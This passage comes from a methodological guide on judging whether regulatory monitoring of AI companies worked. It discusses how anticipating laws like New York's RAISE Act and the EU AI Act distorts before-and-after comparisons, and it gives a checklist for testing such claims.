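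Companies that act before a law takes effect raise their own "before" score. If smaller companies in the comparison group also prepare, they raise that group's "after" score. Both make the law look less effective. Anticipating a law can also make it look more effective. A company might weaken its safety framework in the months before a law starts to enforce it, or hold back a planned disclosure until the deadline. Its conduct would then be unusually poor just before the law took effect, and a return to normal would look like an effect of the law.

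It is hard to get a baseline from before companies began preparing for a law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, so a baseline from late 2026 already includes a year of preparation. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, so the natural baseline is 2023, but the transparency index used different questions then. One solution is to score archived and current versions of company documents with the same questions.

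### Reading a claim that monitoring worked

Few claims will pass every item on this list. A claim that fails an item may still be true, but the item it fails usually indicates which other explanation to check.

- **Are the same actors in both figures?** Recalculate the result for those present throughout, then ask why the others left or joined.
- **Did the questions or the scoring change?** If they did, work out how much stricter or easier the new version would have to be to explain the whole result.
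- **Who supplied the information?** A company that writes its own report will usually score higher than one that others have to research.
- **Is the monitor part of the measure?** A study that counts detection as compliance will always favour organisations that detect things.
- **What happened to similar actors without the monitor?** Check that they really were unaffected, and that they were moving in the same direction beforehand.
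- **When did people first expect to be watched?** The "before" period should end there, which may be long before the law or the audit begins.
- **Did practice change, or only documents?** Look for something costly or hard to fake, such as a delayed release or a log of what staff did after an alert.
- **Where did the excluded people go?** A platform's own compliance rate says nothing about copies on other sites.
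- **How often would chance give the same result?** With a handful of companies, count the possible groupings.
- **What if the missing cases are all bad?** If the conclusion survives that assumption, it is strong. If it doesn't, find out how many bad cases it would take to overturn it.
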